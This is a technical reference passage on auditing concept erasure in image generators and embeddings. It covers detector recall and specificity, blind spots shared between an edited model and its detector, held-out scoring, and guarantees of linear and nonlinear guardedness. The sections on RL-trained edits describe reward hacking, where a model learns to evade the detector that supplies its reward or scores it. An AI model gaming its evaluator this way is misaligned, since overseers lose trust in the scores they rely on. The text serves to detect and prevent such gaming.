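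The scoring rule may also add to the drop. The benchmark's version of MACE replaces erased objects with "sky". If an image shows only sky, the human list is empty, and a single wrong label from the detector reduces the score to 0, even though the detector was right about the other 79 object types. If an image shows a cat and the detector labels the cat but adds one wrong label, the score is still 0.5.

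The perfect 1.000 for ShareGPT4V on the original model is also odd, because its captions would have had to match a full list of objects in all 200 images. Wei and colleagues describe hand-labelling only for the edited models' images, so they may have scored the original model's images more leniently, perhaps only on the object named in the prompt.

Even with these doubts, the result is a good reason not to assume that a detector is as accurate on an edited model's images as on the original's. The benchmark's scores also depend on the detector's accuracy. Wei and colleagues compute erasing ability as the share of images in which the detector doesn't find the concept, so a backpack the detector misses and a ruined image both count as successful erasure.

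### Accuracy can hide missed images

Detectors can miss a great deal even before any edit. Chen and colleagues compared four detectors with their experts' labels, on images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. (The study is online in two versions with the same classifier results, so it counts as one piece of evidence.) NudeNet covered only nudity. The other three covered all three themes:

- CLIP, which chose the closest match among the three themes and the neutral text "an image".
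- MHSC, a small classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder.
- A visual question-answering model, which flagged a theme if the probability of answering "yes" was above 0.5.

For violence, CLIP classified 90.7% of images correctly but detected only 34.95% of the violent ones (its recall). Accuracy was high because few images were violent. CLIP missed about 65% of the violent images, yet all its errors made up only 9.3% of the set, so at most about 14% of the set was violent. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right at least about 86% of the time. A certificate should therefore report recall and specificity separately instead of accuracy alone.

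MHSC did even worse on horror, with a recall of 16.04%. Chen and colleagues don't report specificity, but it follows from their accuracy, recall and F1 scores. The last column below shows the share of images each detector would flag if a model really drew horror in 10% of its images, calculated with the flag-rate formula from the start of this reference.

| Detector | Recall for horror | Implied specificity | Flag rate when the truth is 10% |
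|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC | 16.0% | 97.4% | 3.9% |
| CLIP | 48.2% | 85.5% | 17.9% |
| Question-answering model | 94.8% | 87.0% | 21.2% |

MHSC would make the model look much safer than it is, while the other two detectors would make it look much worse. MHSC's 3.9% is also less informative than it seems, because more than half of those flags would be false alarms.

Chen and colleagues chose the question-answering model because it agreed best with people, and then used it to score 13 erasure methods. Their comparison has the weakness that the EMMA test exposes, because the experts labelled images from the original model and the recall figures may not hold for the 13 edited versions. Recall for horror was high on the images the experts saw, but at a specificity of 87%, the detector would still flag 13% of images from a model that had completely stopped drawing horror.

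Detectors and people disagree partly about where horror or violence begins. Chen and colleagues found MHSC conservative and the question-answering model more sensitive, and they also attribute some discrepancies to abstract and artistic images. A written definition with a few borderline examples would help labellers and let readers of the certificate judge whether they would draw the line in the same place.

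### False alarms after a thorough edit

False positives can make a good edit look like a failure. Xiang and colleagues edited a model with their method, VisualErase, then used two attacks to try to make it produce nudity again. One searches for adversarial prompts, and the other is the text-free probe that had recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model. With a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of cases under the prompt search (36 of 118) and 19.5% under the text-free probe. Their stricter judge found no recognisable nudity under either attack. NudeNet had flagged men's bare chests, clothed people, suits of armour, puppets and textures that looked vaguely like skin.

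The judge combines three scores. Two come from LlavaGuard, the image-safety model, which answers whether explicit anatomy is recognisable and whether the picture as a whole shows a nude. Each of these is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The third is NudeNet's confidence. The judge flags the image only if both LlavaGuard scores are high enough and there is further support, which can be an especially high anatomy score or a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.70. NudeNet can therefore still affect the result in borderline cases.

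Xiang and colleagues checked the judge against 83 labelled images:

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable nudity (19) | 15 | 4 |
| None (64) | 0 | 64 |

Recall is 78.9% (15 of 19). With so few examples, the exact 95% interval runs from 54% to 94%. Specificity is 100%, with a lower bound of about 94%.

Even these intervals are probably too favourable, because Xiang and colleagues chose the judge's four thresholds using the same 83 labels they tested it on. They chose thresholds that avoided false alarms but allowed some misses. That is reasonable for showing that NudeNet overcounts, but a certificate that nothing remains depends on recall. They also don't report recall separately for images from their own edited model, and those images may be harder to judge than the rest.

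The judge's count of zero is still informative. If six of the 118 cases had contained recognisable nudity, even a judge with 54% recall would have had only about a 1% chance of missing all six. With two such cases, the chance would have been about 21%, so the result can't rule out one or two. These figures assume that the misses are independent, which they wouldn't be if the edited model tended to draw nudity in one particular way that the judge fails to recognise.

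The judge is stricter than NudeNet with every model, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Under the text-free probe, the two gave these rates (STEREO is a method designed to withstand adversarial prompts):

| Model | NudeNet | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| STEREO | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 19.5% | 0% |

For the first three models, the judge's rate is a little under half of NudeNet's. At that ratio, the judge would have flagged about ten cases for VisualErase. It flagged none, which suggests that NudeNet's flags on VisualErase were mostly of a different kind.

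Part of the disagreement is about what counts as nudity. VisualErase sometimes draws a blur or a censor-like texture over a body part that would otherwise be explicit. Xiang and colleagues count this as successful removal because nobody can recognise the anatomy. A school that wants an image generator without naked figures might count the same picture as a failure and NudeNet's flag as correct. With only 118 cases, people could label every one and record blurred nudes separately, so that the certificate would serve both kinds of reader.

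The celebrity test shows another way human checking can go wrong. Three of the attacks on the Taylor Swift edit produced eight images that the celebrity detector identified as her. Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight and found no recognisable likeness. They were right to leave the automatic rates in their results uncorrected. Checking only flagged images can reveal false alarms but never misses, so a correction based on it can only make the edit look better. A fair check would also include unflagged portraits, in case some look like her.

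They gave up on a detailed numerical result for tench and showed example images instead, because the ImageNet classifier often gave that label to fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish.

### When people can't look at the images

Some of this material is distressing, and some is illegal. For lawful but disturbing images, such as gore or adult nudity, labellers should be volunteers who know what they will see, work in short sessions and can stop at any time. Small blurred previews are often enough to identify landscapes and ruined images, so labellers need to open only the rest at full size.

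In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, so a test that produces one may itself be an offence. An auditor without specific legal authority shouldn't test whether a model can produce them, even if nobody intends to look at the results.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. Testers have no protection under the amendment while it is only a proposal, so before relying on it, an auditor needs written legal advice that the provision is in force and that the authorisation covers both them, by name or category, and the planned test, including how long they may keep the outputs.

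An authorised organisation could label the images for everyone else. The auditor would supply the edited model, the prompts and the detector, and the organisation would return only the four counts of the confusion matrix and the number of unusable images. The auditor could then calculate recall and specificity from the four counts, and no image would have to leave the organisation.

If no such organisation is available, the auditor can measure lawful parts of the problem separately, such as the detector's recall for nudity in images of adults and its ability to recognise children in ordinary clothed scenes. Good results on both wouldn't show that it recognises the combination, so the certificate should report the two results and state that recall for the prohibited material is unknown.

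## How an edited model and its detector come to miss the same things

An edit can reduce a detector's recall to zero without making the remaining images any harder to recognise. Suppose a model makes 1,000 images, 200 of which show a French horn. A detector flags 160 of those 200, a recall of 80%, and raises no false alarms. An edit then removes just those 160 horns and leaves the other 40. The flag rate falls to zero, but 4% of the images still show a horn. The detector misses all of them, so its recall on the edited model is zero. Dividing the flag rate by the published recall of 80% to correct for missed horns still gives zero.

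The 40 horns are a shared blind spot: a form of the concept that the edited model still produces and its detector doesn't recognise. Few edits would be this selective, but a milder imbalance also distorts the result. Here are three invented edits of the same model:

| Edit | Horns left of the 160 the detector caught | Horns left of the 40 it missed | Flag rate | True rate | Recall after the edit |
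|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 8 | 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Uneven | 2 | 20 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 9% |
| Fully selective | 0 | 40 | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |

The flag rates rank the three edits in exactly the wrong order. If r is the detector's recall on the original model, and the edit leaves a share a of the images it caught and a share b of those it missed, then

recall after the edit = r·a / [r·a + (1 − r)·b]

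Recall stays at r only if a equals b. Published edits are tied to detectors in four ways that could make a smaller than b.

### CLIP on both sides

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP, and so do many of the detectors that score them. Of the five conventional image-safety detectors that Qu and colleagues tested, all but NudeNet rely on it. CLIP score, the average similarity between images and their prompts, is even more common. According to *TILDE* (2026), which introduces another erasure method, essentially all papers on existing methods report it.

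Suppose CLIP's training left only a weak link between the phrase "French horn" and the valveless horns of the 18th century. UCE computes its edit from CLIP's embedding of "French horn", so the edited model might still generate valveless horns. A detector that measures CLIP similarity to "a French horn" might score pictures of those horns below its threshold because of the same weak link.

The overlap is only partial, however. The generator uses CLIP's text encoder, while the detector also uses the image encoder, which works from pixels and can recognise an ordinary horn whatever prompt produced it. The two may also use different CLIP models. A shared blind spot is therefore most likely for unusual forms of a concept, which CLIP connects only loosely with the concept's name.

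Researchers can easily overlook this dependence. *PROBE* (2026), a test for concepts that remain in edited video generators, adds CLIP similarity to its classifiers as a "detector-independent" check. Even if CLIP is independent of those classifiers, it isn't independent of a generator that uses CLIP to encode prompts. *PROBE* also includes human checks, which don't have this problem.

### Detectors that help to make the training images

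When Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift with VisualErase, they used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to find her face in the source images, check the replacement faces, and score the erasure. An image generator redrew her face six times for each of 50 source images, and the detector didn't rank Swift among its top 20 identities for any of the 300 new faces. The researchers kept one new face per source image for training, chosen mainly because it looked natural and fit the scene.

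In effect, the model learned to draw faces in which this detector doesn't find Swift. If a replacement still looked like her to a person but the detector missed the resemblance, it would have passed the automatic check and become part of the training target. The same detector would then have missed similar faces when it scored the edited model. This probably didn't happen often, because the image generator's instructions specified a different, non-famous woman and ruled out lookalikes.

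Using the same detector for training and evaluation also makes comparisons with other methods uneven. Under the text-free probe, the detector found Swift in 94% of cases for STEREO and 6% for VisualErase. STEREO trains by searching for adversarial prompts and does not use this detector, so only VisualErase could have benefited from the detector's errors. Those errors are unlikely to explain the whole 88-point gap, but scoring both models with a second face recogniser would show whether they explain part of it.

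For nudity, Xiang and colleagues added clothing only where NudeNet had marked nudity, and restored the rest of each of the 109 images from the source. If NudeNet missed a bare body part, the "clothed" version would still show it. Training would then have preserved it, because one part of the loss keeps the edited model's predictions on the clothed images close to the original model's. They kept only pairs in which the edit had removed the nudity, so this could have affected only images that wrongly passed this check.

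The stricter judge used for scoring still partly depends on NudeNet. If NudeNet misses nudity in a borderline image, the judge counts the image as clean.

A detector that helped build the training data can still flag many cases after training. Under the prompt search, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of cases for VisualErase, compared with 25.4% for STEREO. But many of the VisualErase flags were false alarms, which don't show what NudeNet missed.

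### Detectors that supply the reward

Some researchers train a model directly on a detector's score, using reinforcement learning. The model generates images, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of image that earned high rewards more likely. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies this to FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer image generator. (FLUX reads prompts through a second text encoder, T5, as well as CLIP, so it depends less on CLIP than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does.)

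For nudity, an image-safety detector called NSFW-Detection-DL gives each image a "neutral" score and a "sensitive" score. The reward is

neutral − 2 × sensitive + CLIP similarity to a version of the prompt without nudity

In an invented example, a clothed figure scored 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive gets 0.7 from the first two terms, and a nude with the scores reversed gets −1.7. But a nude that the detector wrongly scores as 0.9 neutral and 0.1 sensitive also gets 0.7, so those terms don't train the model to stop drawing it. The CLIP term may still penalise it, if CLIP rates it as a poor match for the safe prompt.

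This is an example of reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal in a way that worsens performance on that goal. In unlearning, the model would learn to draw nudity that the detector doesn't recognise instead of learning to stop drawing nudity.

*FlowErase-RL* scores the nudity edit with NudeNet, which was not used in the reward. On 4,703 prompts, the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected fell from 602 to 53. This is good evidence that the edit removed nudity in general, and didn't only hide it from the reward detector.

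Detections rose in only one category, male genitalia, from 4 to 11. The reward detector may have rarely penalised such images, or NudeNet may have raised false alarms. The rise could also be chance. If each of the 15 detections were equally likely to come from either model, the edited one would get 11 or more about 6% of the time. Checking the 11 detections by eye would show whether any were false alarms.

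For objects and styles, the erasure reward is CLIP similarity alone, measured against the prompt with the target removed. Training alternates this with a second reward for unrelated prompts, which also uses CLIP. The object edits are evaluated with ResNet-50, whose recognition rate for ten erased objects fell to an average of 0.77% of its level before the edit. A separate style classifier is used to evaluate the Van Gogh edit.

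Erasure therefore has an independent score in all three tests, but image quality doesn't, because one of the two quality measures is CLIP score. It rose above the unedited model's level in every case:

| Edit of FLUX.1 Schnell | CLIP score before and after | FID before and after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 31.33 → 32.57 | 21.98 → 21.27 |
| Van Gogh | 31.22 → 31.81 | 43.55 → 39.56 |
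| Objects | 31.22 → 31.58 | 43.55 → 46.09 |

Training rewarded CLIP similarity directly, so one would expect the CLIP score to rise even if the images were no better. The paper nonetheless treats the higher score as a sign of better image generation. FID, which wasn't part of the reward, improved for nudity and Van Gogh but got worse for objects. Training on CLIP doesn't guarantee a higher CLIP score, though. When the researchers applied the nudity edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 33.11 to 28.35.

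Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, also use different detectors for the reward and the score. To erase objects, they trained a CLIP-based classifier on 20 object types and rewarded images that it rated unlikely to show the target. For nudity, the reward was 1 minus the probability from a public detector of explicit images. They then measured object erasure with a different image classifier and nudity with NudeNet. On the standard benchmark, NudeNet found 40 exposed body parts (including 17 female breasts), compared with 743 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers warn that a poor reward detector could lead to images that fool it "without true concept removal". The reward detector's flag rate on the same images would help show whether that happened here.

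A detector can also guide training when its score is not the training objective. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) note that the same prompt may produce a concept from some random starting noise but not from other noise. Their method generates 20 images at a time, scores them with a detector, and trains only on the four with the highest scores, weighted in proportion to those scores. When the detector is NudeNet, a nude that it misses scores close to zero and seldom gets into the top four. The edit may still remove such images, because changing the model's weights affects more than the images used for training, but the method doesn't target them.

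UnHype might seem to belong in this group, because its full title calls it "CLIP-Guided". But Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, who introduced it in *UnHype* (2026), don't use CLIP's verdict on an image as a reward. Their method trains a hypernetwork, a small network that generates changes to the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives the CLIP text embedding of the prompt. If the prompt is about an erased concept, it should produce changes that suppress the concept, and otherwise changes close to zero. With c for the unwanted concept and c_m for a substitute, training pushes the edited model's noise estimate towards

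ε(z, c_m) − γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, c_m)]

This is the ESD target with the substitute in place of the empty prompt. No detector scores images during training, so UnHype can't learn to exploit a detector's errors the way a reward-based method can.

UnHype shares a representation with one of its detectors, because CLIP text embeddings control when the edit takes effect and a CLIP image classifier scores three of the erased objects. The control is imprecise, and Wójcik and colleagues found that UnHype partly suppressed harmless prompts about nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats. UnHype could also fail to suppress an erased object if the prompt described it in an unusual way, but the classifier would also be wrong only if it missed the object in the resulting image.

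The CLIP classifier recognised the erased airplanes, ships and birds in 6.6% of images on average, down from 98.1%. In a separate test, ResNet-50 recognised ten other erased objects in 3% of images. That result is stronger evidence of forgetting, because ResNet-50 doesn't use CLIP.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Researchers usually try several versions of an edit and publish the best. If they choose it by the same detector score they later report, the detector has influenced the edit even if it wasn't used in training.

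Xiang and colleagues compared six settings for how much of the network to change in the nudity edit. Under the text-free probe, two settings scored 0%, three scored 0.8% (one case in 118) and one scored 6.8%. They chose one of the two settings that scored 0%, which also tied for the best FID, and reported its 0% in their main results. They openly published the results for all six settings.

Choosing this way favours lucky results. An edit with a true flag rate of 1% has about a 31% chance of producing no flags in 118 cases. If the results of six such edits were independent, the chance that at least one produced no flags would be about 89%. Since all six settings faced the same test cases, the real chance would probably be lower, but still higher than for a single edit.

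A fresh set of prompts for the final test would remove this kind of luck but not a shared blind spot, because the same detector would miss the same forms of the concept on the new prompts. A researcher who used flag rates to choose among the three invented edits at the start of this section would pick the fully selective one, however many prompts the test included, even though it leaves four times as many horns as the even edit.

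### Blind spots or unfamiliar images?

For most of the edits above, the papers show only that the edit and the detector are connected. The claim that the edit removed what the detector recognises and left what it misses is an inference. Wei and colleagues found that three detectors did much worse on edited models' images, which fits this account. It also fits a simpler one, which is that edited models produce many images unlike those the detectors learned from, and detectors do badly on such images.

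Good evidence supports the simpler explanation. Qu and colleagues tested detectors on real and AI-generated images with no unlearning involved. For sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's safety checker was 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. A detector trained on generated images did better on those, scoring 0.815 compared with 0.692 on real images. They also took photographs that three detectors had classified correctly and repainted them as oil paintings, discarding versions in which the content had changed. The detectors generally got fewer right as the painting style became stronger.

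An experiment could separate the two explanations. It needs two detectors, A and B, with similar recall on the original model and different underlying networks. The researchers would edit one copy of the model using A as the reward, a second copy using B, and a third using neither, and would match the edits for general image damage. People who don't know which edit produced which image would then label a random sample from each model, and the researchers would calculate both detectors' recall. The two explanations predict different patterns (the numbers are invented):

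| Edit | If images are only unfamiliar: recall of A, B | If edits exploit their own detector: recall of A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with A | 50%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
| Trained with B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 20% |
| Trained with neither | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

Unfamiliar images could hurt one detector more than the other, but they wouldn't make each detector do worst on the edit it helped train. The two effects could also occur together.

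Labelling would take the most work. The researchers need about 100 images containing the concept from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a recall of 60% from one of 40%. If an edited model draws the concept in 2% of its images, people would have to label about 5,000 of them to find 100. Stopping the edits early, while more of the concept remains, would reduce the number of images to label.

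The work of Komaei Koma and colleagues comes closest to this design. They guided edits with five different networks, used separate detectors for scoring, and had people judge 2,000 images for each of ten methods. With NudeNet as the guide, their addition to ESD cut failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 images, according to the detector Open-NSFW2. The human judgements closely matched the main automated results. The edit therefore removed much more than the particular features NudeNet uses to detect nudity. But their main results count failures and don't give each detector's recall on each model's images, so they don't show whether NudeNet did unusually badly on the edits it guided.

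Under either explanation, an auditor has to measure recall on the edited model, but the remedy for low recall depends on the cause. If the images are merely unfamiliar to the detector, training it further on images from edited models could repair it. If the edit exploited the detector, the auditor needs one that the edit didn't use.

### When another detector does the scoring

Researchers can legitimately train with a detector as long as another one does the scoring. A detector contains useful information about what to remove, and a ban on using it would make some good edits impossible. Komaei Koma and colleagues chose separate scoring detectors explicitly to prevent circular evaluation. Separate scoring can also produce results that are unfavorable to the method. When ResNet-50 scored their object edits, its recognition of the erased object rose slightly for three of the four methods they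 modified, although it stayed below 1.5% for all four.

The edits in this section differ in how far they keep the two roles apart:

| Edit | What shaped it | What scored the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, Taylor Swift | GIPHY Celebrity Detector | GIPHY Celebrity Detector |
| Xiang and colleagues, nudity | NudeNet | LlavaGuard, with NudeNet in borderline cases |
| *FlowErase-RL*, nudity | NSFW-Detection-DL and CLIP | NudeNet |
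| *FlowErase-RL*, objects | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
| Vysotskyi and colleagues, objects | CLIP-based classifier | Separate image classifier |
| Wójcik and colleagues, three objects | CLIP text embeddings, but no detector | CLIP image classifier |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues, nudity | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 |

A second detector is a useful check only if it meets two conditions. It must not share the first detector's errors, so Q16, which is built on CLIP, would be a weak check on an edit that used a CLIP-based reward. It must also be held out, meaning that researchers don't use it in any part of the edit, the tuning or the search for remaining traces. If they use its scores to pick the best of several versions, it is no longer held out.

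### Questions for a published evaluation

A reader can find most forms of dependence by asking the following questions. The answers may be in an appendix, as with the 300 faces that the celebrity detector checked for VisualErase.

- Which detectors and encoders did the researchers use to find, mark or filter the training images?
- Did any detector supply a reward or decide which images received more weight in training?
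- Does the generator read prompts through the same family of encoders that the detector uses?
- How many versions of the edit did the researchers try, and did they choose the final one by the score and on the prompts that they report?
- Did the detector help to train only one of the methods in the comparison?
- Did the researchers change detectors after seeing results, and if so, do they also report the old detector's results?
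- Does a measure of image quality, such as CLIP score, also appear in the reward?
- Did people label any of the edited model's unflagged images, and what recall did the detector have on them?

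## Why removal against one family of classifiers does not cover others

Before anyone erased concepts from image generators, researchers were trying to remove race, gender and age from text embeddings. They too had to show that the removal had worked. If one classifier can't detect gender in an edited embedding, the same may be true of all classifiers, of similar ones, or of only that one. Researchers can test this by training new classifiers on the edited embeddings, and part of the answer has been proved mathematically.

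### When the adversary fails

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to turn tweets into embeddings. One classifier used each embedding to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. Another, called the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same embedding. (The race labels were estimates based on location and wording.) The adversary learned to reduce its own error, while the encoder learned to minimise

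error on sentiment − error on race

so it gained whenever the adversary did worse. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where chance was 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its embeddings. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, yet it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. They repeated the test with other attributes and another task, which was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user:

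| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no removal | Fresh classifier, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary ended near 50% in all four cases. Removal eliminated more than half of the fresh classifier's advantage over chance in the sentiment test, but only about a sixth for gender.

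The adversary's failure was therefore weak evidence even about classifiers built the same way. One likely reason is that the adversary had to adjust to a changing encoder, while the fresh classifier learned from a fixed one. Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. With five adversaries at once, a fresh classifier still recovered race 54.8% of the time, and with ten, the encoder couldn't learn the sentiment task at all. Elazar and Goldberg advise checking the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

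### Removing one direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings. The developers of both methods measured a word's bias by its projection on the difference between "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One method, Hard-Debiased, sets this projection to zero for words that should be neutral. The other, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings with most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users can drop. Both methods score well on the projection, but this test is circular because the same projection guided the edits.

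Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias before the edit and sorted them into two clusters using the standard k-means algorithm, without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | Hard-Debiased, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
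| Nonlinear classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The edits had barely changed the distances between supposedly neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". These tests used the most strongly biased words, so they don't show how much gender information remained in the rest of the vocabulary.

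With two clusters, k-means divides the space with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. So even a linear rule could still detect gender after the edits, which had removed only one of the directions that encoded it.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which no linear classifier can predict a concept from embeddings better than a constant guess. A linear predictor multiplies an embedding x by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b. Embeddings are linearly guarded against a concept if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the embedding. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss used to train most classifiers.

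They proved that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. Let p_i be the share of examples in class i, μ_i the mean embedding of that class, and ℓ the loss. For a convex loss, replacing the predictions within a class by their average can't raise the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. So

expected loss of b + Wx ≥ Σ p_i · ℓ(b + Wμ_i, i)

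If every μ_i equals the same μ, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant prediction b + Wμ, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant. If the means differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor gives a lower log loss than any constant.

The LEACE method makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues tried it on embeddings of short biographies from BERT, an early language model. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

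### Four points that defeat a linear classifier

Suppose each image has an embedding of just two numbers, x and y. Images with a French horn are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and images without one are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the embeddings are linearly guarded. If the correct answer is +1 for a horn and −1 otherwise, the predictor b + w₁x + w₂y has an average squared error of

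1 + b² + w₁² + w₂²

This is lowest when all three numbers are zero, so the best linear predictor ignores the embedding. But the product xy is +1 for every horn and −1 for everything else, so a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates never makes a mistake.

The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. The linear rule "horn if x + y − 1 is positive" gets three of the four points right. Its squared error is 0 on those three and 16 on the fourth, for an average of 4, while always guessing zero has an average of 1. A linear classifier can therefore be right more often than chance on guarded data if it is badly wrong on the rest.

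When guarding is only approximate, a classifier's loss can also be near chance even though its accuracy is high. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 51%, the log loss is 0.673, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss, but the classifier is right every time. An auditor who reports that a classifier is "at chance" should say whether that means loss or accuracy.

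The same paper shows that a linear classifier with more than two labels can get around the guarantee. In the four-point case, the classifier could give each corner its own label and score the labels as x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y. At (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it chooses the first label, and every other point also gets the label of its own corner. Anyone who knows which two corners contain horns can then identify every horn. The scores are linear, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step.

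To test this on real data, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings with an earlier linear method, then trained classifiers whose labels carried as much gender information as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost completely. They also proved that the leak is limited for a simplified type of classifier with only two labels. Ordinary classifiers may leak less because they aren't trained to reveal gender, and two-label classifiers trained to predict profession did leak much less.

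### Erasing curved features

An edit could also remove nonlinear features such as xy. Kernel methods can remove them without listing each one. A kernel is a formula that measures the similarity of two embeddings u and v and equals the dot product of expanded versions of them. For example, the polynomial kernel (γ u·v + α)² expands two coordinates into six features, including their product. A flat boundary in the expanded space can be curved in the original space.

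In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used five kernels and two combinations of them to remove gender from GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. They converted the results back into ordinary embeddings and trained new classifiers to predict whether a word leaned male or female. Before the edit, every kernel classifier was more than 99% accurate. The ranges below cover all seven versions of the edit.

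| Classifier that looks for gender | Same kernel and settings as the edit | Different kernel or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 89–94% |
| Linear | 54% | 54–65% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% |
| Network with one hidden layer | – | 97% |

Changing the settings of the polynomial kernel alone raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. Each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, defines a different set of features, so an edit can remove gender from one set and leave it in another. Combining several kernels in the edit didn't help against the small neural network, which reached 97% every time. The protection carried over only to the sigmoid classifier and, less completely, to the linear one. Protection varied even against the same kernel, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for the polynomial kernel.

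### Attempts to cover every classifier

*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embeddings could contain the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tries to match class distributions, still says that the general task "remains largely an open problem".

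In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for statistical independence, where the embedding gives no information about the concept. If they achieved it exactly, no classifier given only the embedding could predict the concept better than guessing. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce HSIC, a measure that sums the squared strengths of the relationships between embedding and concept that functions from two kernel spaces can detect. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and concept are independent.

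Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator's output with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy among them. On three text datasets, Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The edit reduced accuracy on the useful task more when they had no labels for that task, and also when the training data were skewed. The result is much stronger than protection against one kernel, but it doesn't disprove the conjecture, because Obliviator estimates HSIC from a finite sample and the tests cover a finite set of classifiers.

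*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers from two conditions. The edited representation must be independent of the concept, and a decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the edited one and the concept's value. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to show that training achieved independence.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, ran a similar test on image embeddings. They computed embeddings of celebrity photographs with CLIP and three other encoders, and used LEACE to remove attributes such as high cheekbones. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges are for the four encoders, averaged over 85 attribute pairs:

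| Classifier trained after the edit | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit the edit | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

LEACE mathematically guarantees the 0.5 in the first row, so it provides no evidence about new images. On new people, the linear classifier did slightly better than chance and the neural network recovered most of the attribute.

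Even if an embedding is completely independent of what was removed, someone with other information may still be able to recover it. In an example from He and colleagues, an embedding records only whether two independent coin tosses match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the second toss, but someone who also knows the first can work out the second.

They found a less extreme case in chest X-rays, where they edited the embeddings to try to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. A classifier given both the edited embeddings and the diagnosis could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. The embeddings had seemed to add nothing because a classifier without the diagnosis reached only 0.804, while the diagnosis alone gave 0.886, since patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube.

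### From embeddings to generated images

Many CLIP-based detectors are linear classifiers. If an auditor scales the embeddings to length 1, checking whether their similarity to "a French horn" is above a threshold gives a flat boundary, as does choosing the closer of two texts. Such a detector could miss a concept that a small neural network finds in the same embeddings. He et al. used CLIP's features from just before the step that makes them comparable with text, so their figures may not hold for ordinary CLIP similarity scores.

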